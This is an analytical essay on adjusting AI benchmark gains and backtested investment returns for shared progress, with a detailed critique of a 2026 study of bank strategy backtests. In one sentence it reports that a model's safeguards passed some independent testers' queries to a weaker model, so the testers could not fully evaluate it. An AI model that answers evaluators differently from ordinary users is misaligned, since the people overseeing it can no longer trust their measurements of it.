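# Adjusting AI Benchmark Gains for Progress That All Labs Share

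## Backtests, benchmark scores and the question they share

When a company releases a new AI model, it publishes the model's scores on standard tests, and these are usually higher than its previous model's scores. Rival companies' models tend to improve over the same months, so a higher score alone doesn't show how much of the gain came from the company's own work and how much from progress shared across the field. Adjusting a gain for shared progress means estimating those two amounts.

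This problem arose earlier in finance. Banks and asset managers sell investment strategies using simulated past returns, which can look good simply because the years covered were good for every strategy of that kind. Careful investors therefore compare a strategy with its peers, or with a market index, before they credit the designer with skill. The same comparison can help show whether an AI lab's gain exceeds its peers' gains, but people who quote test scores are often asking a different question.

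### Backtests and live periods

A backtest is the record of returns that a strategy would have earned if its rules had been applied to past data. Suppose a bank writes a rule today to buy, each January, the fifty shares that rose most in the previous year. The bank can run that rule on prices going back to 2010 and chart attractive returns, although nobody invested this way. The live period starts at launch, when clients can put money in and the returns become real. Liu (2026), in *Evaluating Structured Strategy Backtests*, split the records of 1,726 marketed strategies at their launch dates. The backtests averaged 13.7 years and the live periods 5.6 years.

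At launch, the record has no live part yet, so the buyer, typically a pension fund or a sovereign wealth fund, has only the simulation to go on. Liu describes such a buyer as unsure both how much of the record will hold up in real trading and whether it came from skill or from a good period for that type of strategy.

Both doubts are reasonable. "You never see a bad backtest," Josh Diedesch of the Californian teachers' pension fund CalSTRS said in Chief Investment Officer, a trade magazine. A firm that tries many trading rules will market the ones that came out well. Bailey, Borwein and colleagues (2014) pointed out in *Pseudo-Mathematics and Financial Charlatanism* that analysts rarely report how many versions they tried, so investors can't tell how much of a good record comes from trying many versions. The law firm Morgan Lewis (2026) reports that FINRA, which oversees US brokers, still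 appears sceptical of using backtests to project returns, even in a proposal that would loosen its rules on projections.

Comparison helps with the second doubt. Whatever one compares a result with is its baseline: a market index, a group of similar strategies, the strategy's own earlier record. If the share-buying rule returned 9% in a year when similar rules averaged 8%, the 9% is perfectly accurate and the designer's contribution is about one percentage point. (Finance writers usually call a baseline a "benchmark", a word with another meaning in AI.)

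### Benchmark scores on release day

In AI, a benchmark is a fixed set of tasks used to score models. GPQA Diamond, for instance, consists of hard questions in physics, chemistry and biology. The score is usually the percentage of tasks the model gets right.

AI labs normally report a new model's scores on the day of release, in a table that also includes their own previous model and a few rivals. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's 2026 release announcement, compares the new model with OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, three models from Anthropic and one from Google, though many of the rivals' cells are blank. Each score is the best that the model reached at any effort setting (roughly, how much computation it may spend on an answer). Footnotes record special conditions, such as an extra message about writing clean code that Astra received on one coding benchmark.

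On Terminal-Bench Science 0.1, a benchmark of scientific research tasks, OpenAI's score rose from 22.4% to 64.6% between the two models. Anthropic's score also rose, from 21.4% with Claude Fable 5 to 52.6% with its successor, Fable 5.1, which makes OpenAI's jump less startling.

The size of a benchmark gain depends on the baseline. Anthropic announced Claude Fable 5.2 on November 9, 2026, in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*. According to the table on the product page, *Claude Fable 5.2*, the model scores 49.1% on the coding benchmark FrontierCode 2.0. That is 16.7 points above Fable 5.1, but only 6.3 points above GPT-6 Astra, the best model from another lab in the table. Other labs also kept releasing models, and by the end of November the independent testing firm Artificial Analysis (2026) had reported on new GPT-6.2 models from OpenAI and another Gemini 4 model from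 Google.

Labs also choose which benchmarks to show. In *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders*, Baack, Buschek and Bohacek (2026) counted 231 benchmarks that 11 developers highlighted across 139 model releases in 2025. Of these, 63.2% appeared in only one developer's announcements, and 38.5% in a single release. Even the most popular, a mathematics competition called AIME 2025, appeared in fewer than half of the announcements. Baack and colleagues regard the highlighted scores as a curated subset of what labs measure internally, presented to an audience that includes prospective customers. This selection is the closest equivalent in AI to leaving out bad backtests. It also makes it harder to compare a model with its peers, because for many of these benchmarks, any scores for rival models appear only in announcements by the developer that chose the test.

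The selection can matter a great deal. GPT-6 Astra gained 42 points on Terminal-Bench Science but 0.3 points on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, which combines several tests into one number (61.2, up from 60.9 for GPT-5.6 Sol). OpenAI published both the Terminal-Bench Science and the index results.

### Logits, and the trouble with percentage points

Suppose a model scores 60% on a benchmark and its successor scores 78%. The obvious measure of the gain is 18 percentage points. A better one starts from the odds of success, which are the chance of getting a task right divided by the chance of getting it wrong. At 60% the odds are 0.60/0.40, or 1.5. At 78% they are 0.78/0.22, or about 3.55. The logit is the natural logarithm of the odds:

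logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p))

The two logits are 0.41 and 1.27, so the gain is 0.86 logits.

Percentage points are misleading near the ceiling because so few are left to gain. A model at 90% cannot gain 18 points, but it can gain 0.86 logits, which would take it to about 95.5% and multiply its odds of success by roughly 2.4, the same factor as in the first case. In GPT-6 Astra's table, the model beat its predecessor by 1.4 points on both GPQA Diamond (94.6% to 96.0%) and the coding benchmark DeepSWE (72.7% to 74.1%). The GPQA Diamond gain removed about a quarter of the remaining errors (0.31 logits), while the DeepSWE gain removed about a twentieth (0.07 logits).

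There is a theoretical reason for the logit as well. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, treat a score as an S-shaped function of the gap between a model's capability and a benchmark's difficulty. The curve is nearly flat where the benchmark is much too hard or much too easy, and steep in between:

score = σ(α(C − D))

Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, α is a slope that varies by benchmark, and σ is the S-shaped logistic function. Taking the logit undoes the S-curve and leaves α(C − D), which is linear in capability.

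In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) use logits to break down the gain from Meta's Llama 2 70B to OpenAI's GPT-4.5, two leading models from different years. On MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, the models score 30.2% and 84.6% after a correction for guessing, a gain of 54.4 points, or 2.5 logits. The researchers warn that breaking down the gain in points would bias the attribution, because a point near the top of the scale takes more progress than a point in the middle.

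The logit conversion has limits. A score of exactly 100%, which Astra reached on a hacking test called ExploitBench, has no finite logit. Because α varies between benchmarks, half a logit on one is not the same amount of progress as half a logit on another. If the answer key contains mistakes, the real ceiling is below 100%, but the formula still assumes 100%. Near the ceiling, the conversion magnifies noise as well as real differences. On a benchmark of 200 questions, a rise from 94.6% to 96.0% would amount to about three more right answers. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026) counts a benchmark as increasingly saturated when the gaps between the top models are small relative to the uncertainty of the test. By then, most of the questions no longer distinguish the leading models from one another. As *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) argues, the information comes from questions whose difficulty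 is close to the limit of what current models can do.

### The three parts of a gain

Once a gain is in logits, it is possible to write it as a sum:

reported gain = shared trend + own advance + measurement error

The shared trend is the rise in scores common to the labs, which comes from causes they also share, such as growing computing power and published methods. Few people seriously doubt that it exists. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026), which follows major releases from six developers, finds that the best score on every major benchmark it covers climbed steadily between 2020 and 2025.

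The own advance is the part of the lab's gain that exceeds the shared trend. It can be negative, if the lab improved but its rivals improved more. It also need not reflect any special ingenuity, because a lab that merely bought more computing power than the others will show an own advance too. (Mertens and colleagues separate computing power from technique, so their "shared algorithmic progress" is narrower than the shared trend.)

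Measurement error is any part of the change in score that does not come from a change in what the model can do. Some of it is due to chance. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical text on training language models, gives the example of two models that each answer 200 questions and score about 90%. Each score has a standard error of about 2.1 points and the difference between them has one of about 3.0, so a one-point gain is indistinguishable from zero. The rest of the error comes from differences in how the tests were run. If the old model ran with different prompts or a different way of extracting answers, that affects the measured gain, which is why *What Broke & Why* calls for running both models through the identical test.

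Discrepancies of this sort are easy to find. On Terminal-Bench Science 0.1, OpenAI reports a score of 64.6% for GPT-6 Astra, while its competitor Anthropic reports 68.1% for the same model. The 3.5-point gap is larger than some of the gains that labs announce.

A lab publishes only the sum of its own advance, the trend all labs share, and error. Separating these three parts requires other evidence, namely a second test to estimate the error and other labs' scores to estimate the trend. The lab's own advance is what remains after subtracting both, so it includes any mistake in either estimate.

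### Three things "the gain survives" can mean

Someone who asks whether a gain survives scrutiny may be asking whether an independent tester finds the same score, whether the model gained more than its peers did over the same period, or whether the lab is improving faster than it used to. People mix up these questions, but their answers can differ for a single release.

Suppose a lab called Northfield releases a model that scores 78% on a benchmark where the model it released six months earlier scored 60%. An outside firm runs both models and gets the same scores, so they are accurate. Over the same six months, the typical rival went from 58% to 78%, a gain of 0.94 logits against Northfield's 0.86. In the half-year before that, Northfield's score rose only from 48% to 60%, or 0.49 logits. Northfield is therefore improving much faster than it used to, but slightly more slowly than the typical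 rival.

Different figures would reverse these verdicts. If rivals had gained 0.40 logits and Northfield had gained 1.20 in the previous half-year, Northfield would be pulling ahead of its rivals even as its own progress slowed. If the outside firm had measured 74% for the new model, the reported score would be wrong, but the corrected gain of 0.64 logits would still exceed the rivals' 0.40.

Buyers need the first answer. A company that wants a model to write software cares what the model can do and what it costs, not whether the improvement came from methods that every lab uses. (An investor does care about the source of a return, because an index fund will supply the common part for a small fee.) Independent testers can add what release tables tend to leave out. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* puts the model at 65 on its index, against a median of 40 for comparable models,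 and reports that the average task on the index cost $26.54 and took 44 minutes. Testers can also run rival models under the same conditions, as the research group Epoch AI did with its own standard software. In that test, Fable 5 solved 88% of the hardest tier of the FrontierMath benchmark and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved about 75%, according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*.

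An outside score can differ from the lab's own without dishonesty on either side. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* describes testers who could not fully evaluate the model because its safeguards passed some of their queries to a weaker model. Agreement between the scores doesn't prove they are accurate either, because if the questions leaked into the training data, a second tester using the same questions will get the same inflated score.

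Researchers who assign credit need the second answer. Mertens and colleagues ask whether leading developers have a "secret sauce" or rely mostly on computing power and common methods. The answer bears on whether one firm or country could hold a lead and how quickly others would catch up.

The third answer matters most to those who worry that AI development could speed up dangerously, for example because AI systems take over AI research. Ho and colleagues show that their capability scale can be used to detect such an acceleration. A comparison between labs could miss it. If every lab doubled its pace in the same year, each would look average beside the others, and subtracting the shared trend would remove the acceleration from every lab's result. Detecting it requires comparing the labs' current pace with their own earlier pace.

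## Why backtests overstate live returns, and what peers reveal

Investment strategies usually earn less after launch than they did in their backtests. The designer may have kept the luckiest of many trading rules, or launched the strategy after a good run for its whole style. Competitors may have copied it, or the simulation may have ignored trading costs. Comparing the strategy with its peers helps to tell these causes apart, because some reduce the returns of every similar strategy and others affect only that one.

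### Luck, timing, crowding and costs

The course page *Week 10* uses twenty years of simulated monthly returns for strategies with no real edge to show how much a designer can gain by keeping the luckiest of many rules. A single strategy had a Sharpe ratio (average return above cash divided by the volatility of that return) of −0.15, while the best of 500 had a ratio of 0.51. *Statistical Overfitting and Backtest Performance* (Bailey, Ger and colleagues, 2014) describes an online tool that finds the best trading rule for one random series and then applies it to a second. In most runs, the rule does poorly on the second series.

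Launch timing can also make a strategy's backtest look better than its live returns. Styles such as value investing (buying shares that are cheap relative to the company's accounts) have good and bad years, and a new product is easier to sell after the good ones. Financial Advisor's *Think A Smart Beta Index Sounds Too Good To Be True?* describes a report on 125 "smart beta" indexes, which weight shares by some rule other than company size. Their outperformance peaked, on average, six months before launch. It averaged 2.8% a year in five-year backtests and 0.7% a year over five years of live results. Those figures fit the timing explanation, but they would look much the same if the designers had picked rules that had done well by luck.

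When many investors buy the shares that a rule selects, this crowding pushes up prices, and later buyers earn less. A simulation can also leave out commissions, the gap between buying and selling prices, and the manager's fee, all of which clients pay.

| Cause | Raw return after launch | Return relative to peers after launch |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping the best of many rules | Falls at once | Falls, unless the peers' records are equally lucky |
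| Launching after a good run | Falls when the style's run ends | Stays about the same |
| Crowding | Falls as money arrives | Falls if investors copy this strategy in particular; stays about the same if they crowd into the whole style |
| Omitted costs | Falls at once, if live returns are net of costs | Falls only if the strategy costs more to run than its peers |

If the peers' returns also come from backtests, their average already contains the typical amount of luck, so subtracting it leaves only the luck above that amount. In an industry where everyone overfits, a badly overfitted strategy would look normal. An older index is a safer comparison because its designers fixed its rules before the newer strategies existed.

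### Alpha and loading

Subtracting a baseline fairly requires knowing how strongly the strategy responds to it. The usual tool is a regression on a single index:

r = alpha + beta × index + error

Here r is the strategy's return in a given period and "index" is the baseline's return, both measured above the return on cash. Beta, also called the loading, is how many points the strategy tends to move when the index moves one point. Alpha is the average return that the index does not explain. The error is what is left in each period, and it averages zero over the sample.

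Suppose a bank shows clients this five-year backtest:

| Year | Index | Strategy | 1.5 × index | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4% | 7% | 6% | +1 |
| 2 | 12% | 17% | 18% | −1 |
| 3 | 8% | 11% | 12% | −1 |
| 4 | 16% | 25% | 24% | +1 |
| 5 | 10% | 15% | 15% | 0 |
| Average | 10% | 15% | 15% | 0 |

The strategy made money every year and returned 15% on average, compared with 10% for the index. But the best-fitting line has a beta of 1.5, so alpha is 15 − 1.5 × 10 = 0. A client could have earned the same average return by borrowing to hold one and a half times as much of the index.

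If the index then averages 2% in the live period, the strategy should earn about 3%. Its return has dropped by 12 points and its lead over the index has shrunk from five points to one. Neither drop reflects a loss of skill, since the backtest showed none. Simply subtracting the index's return from the strategy's would wrongly suggest such a loss, because it assumes a loading of 1.

Because the regression's errors must average zero, a lucky streak ends up in alpha. If the bank had tried hundreds of variants and kept one that happened to earn two extra points a year, the backtest would have an alpha of 2%, and only returns from after the choice could show that it was accidental. If raw returns fall and alpha does not, the likely cause is the common factor. If alpha falls as well, selection and crowding into that particular strategy are possible causes.

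### From matched portfolios to peer averages

A broad market index is a poor baseline for a fund that buys only small, cheap companies, since such companies can do well for a decade regardless of the fund manager's skill. *Measuring Mutual Fund Performance with Characteristic-Based Benchmarks* (Daniel, Grinblatt and colleagues, 1997) instead compared the shares in each fund with passive portfolios of similar shares. It built 125 of these portfolios by sorting shares on company size, the ratio of book value to market value, and the previous year's return. Among more than 2,500 equity funds between 1975 and 1994, it found some ability to pick shares that beat their matched portfolios, particularly in aggressive-growth funds, but no ability to move between types of share at the right time.

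That method requires each fund's holdings, which funds disclose only every few months. *Mutual fund performance evaluation with active peer benchmarks* (Hunter, Kandel and colleagues, 2014) needs only each fund's returns and category. Its baseline is an equal investment in every fund in the same category, which an investor who couldn't choose between the funds might buy. Peer comparison is also common in managers' contracts. *Peer versus Pure Benchmarks in the Compensation of Mutual Fund Managers* (Tang) finds that 71% of fund managers have pay that depends on their performance relative to peers.

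Hunter and colleagues start with a standard regression on four factors: the market, company size, cheapness and recent price momentum. They first run it on the peer average. The errors reflect what the funds were doing in common that the four factors miss, such as favouring technology shares in the 1990s. They then add these errors to each fund's own regression as a fifth factor.

The shared part of a fund's alpha can be large. The average fund in the large-company growth category had an alpha of 0.55% a month in 1998–2000, then −0.25% a month in 2001–2003. An investor who judged one such fund in 2000 by the four factors alone would have credited its manager with a gain that the whole group shared. Before Hunter and colleagues added the peer factor, 37% of fund pairs in the same category had errors with a significant positive correlation. Afterwards 13% did, compared with about 5% expected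 by chance.

Some skill remained after peer adjustment. When Hunter and colleagues ranked funds by their peer-adjusted results over three years, the top quarter beat the bottom quarter the following year in eight of nine categories.

There is a small flaw in the formula. Hunter and colleagues include the judged fund in its own peer average, which makes it look more ordinary than it is. With N funds in the group, the measured gap is

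fund − average of all = (1 − 1/N) × (fund − average of the others)

If four funds return 5% and a fifth returns 10%, the fifth is four points above the average of all five but five points above the average of the others. In a regression, the fund's own luck appears on both sides, which pushes its estimated loading on the group upwards. This hardly matters in a category of two hundred funds, but Hunter and colleagues accept categories as small as five. Liu uses a leave-one-out mean to remove this correlation. Comparisons of AI labs need the same correction, because there are only a few leading labs to average.

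A poorly matched baseline is a more serious problem because it can produce alpha without any skill. The S&P 500 index of large American companies has no manager, but City AM's *Mutual fund performance* cites research that gave it an alpha of 0.82% against the four standard factors for 1980–2005. The same kind of calculation gave an index of smaller, cheaper companies an alpha of up to 7.5% for 1995–2004, while London's FTSE 100 had consistently negative alphas between 1992 and 2013.

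Peer groups can mislead in the same way. Hunter and colleagues give the example of growth funds that all buy recent winners, a few much more aggressively than the rest. When recent winners do well, the aggressive funds will beat the peer average and seem skilled. A regression with a momentum factor would show that they only had a higher loading on that factor. Hunter and colleagues therefore recommend using peers together with known factors wherever those exist.

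Fund managers can also exploit a poorly matched index. Hunter and colleagues cite Sensoy's finding that 31.2% of the funds he studied tracked another index more closely than the one they had chosen for comparison. Investors put more money into funds that beat their chosen index, which gives managers a reason to pick one that is easy to beat.

### How far returns fall

The best-known evidence on products that banks sell comes from Antti Suhonen, Matthias Lennkh and Fabrice Perez. They studied 215 "alternative beta" strategies, which follow fixed rules to capture known sources of return such as value or momentum. LeCompte's *Live Performance of Alternative Beta Products* reports a median Sharpe ratio of 1.20 in the backtests and 0.31 live, a drop of 73%. Only 18 of the strategies did as well live as in the backtests, and 65 had negative live Sharpe ratios. Mathematical Investor's *Backtest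 overfitting in smart beta investments* (2017) reports that the median drop was still 62% when the researchers compared only the three years on either side of each launch, so the financial crisis of 2008–2009 doesn't explain the result.

All four causes could lower raw Sharpe ratios, so comparing simple and complex strategies is more informative. A rule with many filters and parameters gives its designer more settings to try, so selection should hurt complex strategies most. Alpha Architect's *Quantifying Backtest Overfitting in Alternative Beta Strategies* (2018) reproduces the summary from the study by Suhonen and his co-authors, which found that the most complex strategies lost over 30 percentage points more of their Sharpe ratio than the simplest. For four types of strategy, the study also measured alpha against the factor that each strategy was supposed to capture. These alphas fell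 by half after launch, so the factors' own bad years cannot account for the whole decline. However, LeCompte points out that markets may have adapted to the strategies, which would also lower alpha.

One of the four types, strategies sold as value investing, had a positive loading on the value factor in backtests, but Alpha Architect notes that this loading disappeared once the strategies went live. Adjusting their live returns with the backtest's loading would therefore have meant using the wrong baseline.

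Published research shows crowding more clearly, because we know roughly when other investors could learn of a strategy. McLean and Pontiff (2016), in *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?*, collected 97 characteristics that academic papers had linked to later share returns. For each one, they simulated buying the fifth of shares that the paper favoured and betting against the opposite fifth. These portfolios earned an average of 0.582% a month over the periods the papers studied. Compared with that average, returns were 26% lower between the end of the study period and publication, and 58% lower after publication.

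The first drop, 26%, happened before most investors could have read the papers, so McLean and Pontiff treat it as the most that selection could explain. They attribute the remaining 32 points to people trading on the published findings. As evidence, they report that trading in the relevant shares increased after publication, and that returns ended up lowest for shares that were easy and inexpensive to trade.

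McLean and Pontiff also, in effect, adjusted for peers by subtracting the average return across all the portfolios each month from each portfolio's return that month. This removes any general decline in the profits from such strategies. The adjusted returns still fell 53% after publication. The effects of investors crowding into one newly published idea therefore remain after a comparison with peers, as do the effects of selection, so a fall relative to peers doesn't prove overfitting.

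In *Why and how systematic strategies decay*, Falck, Rej and Thesmar (2021) tried to separate the effect of overfitting from that of investors trading a strategy's returns away. They rebuilt 72 published strategies, dropped those whose results they couldn't reproduce reasonably well, and found that Sharpe ratios fell by 43% on average after publication. The year of publication alone explained 30% of the variation in this decline, with newer strategies losing more. Signs of overfitting, such as a complicated formula or dependence on a few extreme observations, explained another 15%. Measures of how easily investors could trade the returns away added very little.

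The 15% is a share of the differences between strategies, not of the average drop, although Liu cites the paper as finding that overfitting caused most of the decline. A cause that took the same 30% off every strategy would explain none of those differences. The year of publication doesn't separate overfitting from competition either, because researchers may have resorted to more far-fetched rules as the good ones ran out, or hedge funds may have become quicker to copy new findings. Falck and colleagues conclude that both overfitting and competition contributed.

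Investors often correct for this overstatement by halving any backtested Sharpe ratio. Harvey and Liu (2015), in *Backtesting*, call that a serious mistake, because a very high Sharpe ratio is unlikely to be pure luck and should be cut only moderately, while a marginal one should be cut severely. The argument is statistically sound, but Falck and colleagues found that a backtest's statistical strength only weakly predicted how much of its performance would last.

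Even the large drops may understate how much strategies deteriorate after launch, because a study that includes only surviving products will miss the worst cases. According to Risk.net's *Banks shelving alternative beta products at increasing pace*, banks had retired two in five of the strategies in one database, and the retired ones had on average deteriorated more after launch than the rest.

### Selection against common factors

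*The Smart Beta Mirage* (Huang, Song and Xiang, 2024) is the most direct attempt to rule out common factors. It followed 238 American exchange-traded funds, which trade like shares, and the 223 smart-beta indexes that these funds track. The indexes had an average alpha of 2.77% a year against the market before their funds were listed, and −0.44% afterwards.

Costs explain little of the decline. The −0.44% is the index's return, which excludes costs. The funds' alpha was −0.59% before fees and −0.87% after, so costs and fees together took less than half a point, compared with a fall of more than three points in the indexes.

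To test for a common factor, Huang and colleagues compared each index with the oldest one of the same theme, such as the Russell 1000 Value for value indexes. The newer indexes beat the oldest by 2.74% a year before listing and trailed it by 0.93% afterwards. Adjusting for factor loadings gave a similar result. If the change had come from a good period and then a bad one for the whole theme, such as value investing, the old index should have risen and fallen with the newer ones.

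The researchers also found little sign that crowding caused the drop. Large funds should move prices more, but the indexes behind them lost 2.3 points, compared with 4.2 for those behind smaller funds. Academic publication wasn't responsible either, since the drop was still about three points when the researchers used only returns from after the relevant papers had appeared.

Selection was the remaining explanation, and the differences between indexes support it. The decline was larger for indexes that combined several factors and for those the fund company had helped design. It was smaller when several funds tracked the same index, which makes it harder to tailor the rules to one product. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that the designers may not have known they were overfitting.

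Their case against timing is weaker. They argue that if companies launched funds after a good run, outperformance should be greatest just before listing, but it was only 1.21% in the final year. However, the report described by Financial Advisor found that outperformance peaked six months before launch. The size of the decline also depends on the window. From the year before listing to the year after, alpha fell by half a point against the market, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero, and by a clear 1.6 points against the oldest index of the same theme.

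Returns on bank strategies may depend more on common factors than these funds' returns do. Risk.net's *Alt risk premia study finds 'zero alpha', clear beta to bonds* describes research in which ordinary market exposures explained up to two-thirds of the returns on portfolios of such products. Liu, who also studied strategies sold by large institutions, concludes that the backtests mostly reflect conditions that favored the whole group before launch.

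## What 1,726 marketed strategies show against their peers

Liu's conclusion comes from comparing each strategy with others of its style over the same months, in a sample eight times as large as the one in the study that Alpha Architect summarised. The paper, an April 2026 preprint, leaves little doubt that returns drop after launch. It is much less certain that shared conditions explain most of the drop, because the main comparison changes the units of measurement when it introduces the peers, and several of the paper's tables point to a decline specific to each strategy.

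### The data and its owner

Ten financial institutions, which Liu does not name, launched the 1,726 strategies between 2009 and 2025, about two-thirds of them in 2019–2024. Equity strategies make up 39% of the sample and commodity strategies 21%. The rest are in interest rates, currencies, credit or a mixture. Liu sorts the strategies by style into seven groups: carry, hedging, momentum, value, factor, liquidity and "multi premia", which combines several styles. Of the total, 808 are carry strategies, which try to earn the income from higher-yielding assets.

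Liu works for Resonanz Capital, a Frankfurt asset manager that supplied the data under a licence that forbids sharing it. The paper discloses this, and Liu states that the firm had no part in the design, analysis or writing and no financial interest in the particular strategies studied. The firm does have an interest in strategies of this kind. Opalesque's *Resonanz Capital launches first UCITS liquid alternatives fund* (2025) describes a €206 million fund that invests in them and uses the firm's own platform to select and compare them. The firm's chief executive, Weber (2024), also recommended bank strategies in *QIS* as a more liquid alternative to hedge funds, based on a simulation for 2012–2023 that left out some of the fees.

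A firm that selects bank strategies for a living benefits if clients distrust raw backtests and want peer comparisons, but evidence that the strategies tend to disappoint doesn't help sell a fund that holds them. The bigger problem is that outsiders can't rerun the regressions, though they can check whether the published equations and tables support the conclusions. Most of the criticisms below rest on such checks, which Liu did not make.

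### Two baselines

Liu compares each strategy's return in the year before launch, which is the last year of the backtest, with its return in the year after. (A second set of results uses six months on each side.) Because some strategies are far riskier than others, Liu rescales each return to what it would have been at an annual volatility of 10%:

rescaled return = return × 10% / volatility

A strategy that earned 2% with a volatility of 4% has a return of 5% when rescaled to a volatility of 10%. Dividing the rescaled return by 10% gives the strategy's Sharpe ratio, which is 0.5.

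The peer baseline is a leave-one-out mean. On each day, it averages the returns of all the strategies in a style group except the one being judged:

peer average for strategy i = (sum of the other strategies' returns) / (n − 1)

Here n is the number of strategies in the group with a return that day. Liu subtracts the peer average over the year from the strategy's own return, which implicitly assumes that every strategy has a loading of 1.

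On any given day, some of those peers are still in their backtests, so Liu repeats the main tests using only peers that had already launched and gets nearly the same results.

The external baseline is a market index that depends on the strategy's asset class. Equity strategies, for example, get the MSCI ACWI, which covers shares worldwide, and commodity strategies get a Bloomberg commodity index. A fixed rule assigns the index, so nobody could pick one to make a particular strategy look better. For this baseline, Liu regresses each strategy's daily live returns on its index and keeps the alpha.

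### Returns before and after launch

The average rescaled return fell from 4.1% in the year before launch to 1.0% in the year after. With six-month windows, it fell from 3.6% to 1.5%. Returns exclude transaction costs both before and after launch, so costs can't explain the drop. Commodity strategies fell from 6.5% to 2.1%, while interest-rate strategies fell from 1.9% to 1.1%, a change too small to distinguish from chance. Individual results varied widely, and about 41% of all strategies did better in their first live year than in the year before it.

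Liu then asks whether strategies with better backtests also did better once live. Each coefficient below is the number of extra points of live return associated with one extra point of rescaled return in the year before launch. The regressions compare strategies of the same style and launch year, and control for each strategy's volatility, backtest length and return in earlier years.

| Live result | Coefficient | Standard error | t-statistic |
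|---|---|---|---|
| Rescaled return, no baseline | 0.137 | 0.025 | 5.5 |
| Return relative to peers | 0.034 | 0.013 | 2.6 |
| Alpha against the index | 0.025 | 0.012 | 2.1 |

A backtest 10 points better was associated with a live return 1.4 points better, but a lead over peers only 0.3 points larger. The coefficient falls by 75% when returns are measured against peers, and by slightly more when they are measured against the index. Liu infers that a backtest mostly captures the environment before launch, and calls the remaining information economically negligible.

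That verdict rests on coefficients for only the last year of each backtest, with the earlier years held constant. Liu doesn't publish the coefficient on the earlier years, so the results don't show how well a complete backtest predicts live returns, which is what a buyer would want to know.

One year of live returns is also a poor test of a backtest, even a sound one. At 10% volatility, chance alone gives one-year returns a standard deviation of about 10 points. The live returns in the sample have a standard deviation of 11.7 points. If daily returns are independent, chance accounts for roughly 73% of the variance, and lasting differences between strategies for at most 27%. A backtest free of overfitting would then have a coefficient of 0.27 or less, so 0.137 is low but far from strong evidence against the backtests.

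### A change of units

The first row of the table uses rescaled live returns, while the second uses ordinary ones, according to Liu's equation for the peer-relative return. Suppose the strategy that earned 2% with a volatility of 4% had peers that averaged 1%. Its result would be 5% in the first row and 1% in the second. Subtracting the peers' return accounts for one point of the four-point difference, and dropping the rescaling accounts for the other three. The index row has the same problem because Liu estimates alpha from ordinary daily returns.

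The caption of an appendix table contradicts the equation by describing the peer-relative returns as rescaled. If the caption were right, the objection would not apply, but the table's figures fit the equation better. The spread of results across strategies is 11.7 points for rescaled returns and 6.2 for peer-relative ones. Peers explain only 7.4% of the typical strategy's day-to-day variance, so removing their influence from returns with a spread of 10 points from chance alone should leave a spread of about 9.6. A fall to 6.2 is hard to explain unless most of these strategies had volatilities well below 10% and Liu used their returns without rescaling them.

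If the unit conversion caused the whole reduction in spread, it alone would lower the coefficient from 0.137 to about 0.07, and the comparison with peers would account only for the remaining fall to 0.034. This is a rough upper estimate of the conversion's effect, because subtracting the peers must also narrow the spread a little.

The change in units can't fully explain the smaller coefficient. Converting every return at one fixed rate would shrink the coefficient and its standard error equally, leaving the t-statistic unchanged. Here the t-statistic fell from 5.5 to 2.6, so the link between backtests and live results did get weaker. Some of that weakening may still be a side effect of the units, because each strategy has its own conversion rate, and without the rescaling the most volatile strategies dominate the results and add noise.

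To address the objection that the adjustment only adds noise, Liu tests whether the raw and index-adjusted coefficients are equal. The test rejects equality, with a z-statistic of 4.03. But it would also reject equality after a pure change of units. Halving every live return would halve the coefficient and its standard error, and the same test would give a z of about 2.5.

The agreement between the two baselines does not help either, because both calculations switch from rescaled to ordinary returns, and that switch could explain the agreement. Liu argues that the agreement is unlikely to be an accident of construction because the peer average and the indices draw on entirely different information. That would be a good argument if the calculations did not share the switch.

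### What the regressions had already removed

The regressions' fixed effects are a second reason to doubt that peers could account for a 75% fall. Each regression has a separate intercept for each of the 104 combinations of style and launch year, so the coefficient depends only on differences between strategies of the same style that launched in the same year.

Suppose two carry strategies launched on the same day, and one earned 6% in its first year while the other earned 2%. Their peer averages are almost identical because each covers the same 807 strategies apart from one. If the average is 3%, subtracting it leaves 3% and −1%. The gap is still four points, so a coefficient built from such gaps would stay the same. Subtracting the peer average can make a difference only for strategies launched in different months of the same year.

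*Common Errors* (Matsa and Gormley, 2014) examines the standard ways of removing influences that a whole group shares. It shows that adjusting only the outcome for its group average gives inconsistent estimates, which stay wrong however large the sample, and that researchers should use fixed effects instead. Liu's first row uses fixed effects. On this view, its estimate of 0.137 already excludes most of the shared conditions, and the lower rows remove them again less reliably.

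Another of Liu's results supports the same conclusion. If shared conditions had produced the link between backtests and live returns, adding the index's live return to the regression as a control should have weakened that link. With six-month windows, adding the control changed the coefficient only slightly, from 0.210 to 0.214. The coefficient for alpha over the same six months was 0.025.

Liu takes this contrast as a sign that measuring performance relative to an index removes a real common factor. That is possible if the strategies differed in their exposure to the factor, for example if those with the best backtests were the most exposed to shares and shares kept rising after launch. Alpha would adjust for each strategy's exposure, whereas a single control assumes that all strategies respond equally. But the change of units would produce the same contrast without any common factor. The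 paper doesn't include a regression using ordinary live returns with nothing subtracted, which would show how much of the fall is due to the units.

The peer baseline may miss important shared conditions. Liu's style groups cut across asset classes, so a currency carry strategy is compared with credit carry and many other kinds of strategy. A good run for currency carry alone would barely move the average of 808 strategies and would look like skill. The 7.4% of daily variance that Liu considers meaningful is small for a factor that is supposed to explain most of a backtest. Narrower groups might explain more.

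The indices are an even worse match for many strategies. When Liu simply subtracted the index's return from the strategy's, the median strategy trailed its index by 3.0 points in the first live year. For a strategy designed to make money whether shares rise or fall, trailing a world share index mostly means that shares did well.

### The decline relative to peers

Liu calls the live return minus the backtested return "decay", so a negative number means the strategy did worse live than in its backtest. Decay relative to peers is more informative than the coefficients above, because poor returns across the whole style shouldn't affect it.

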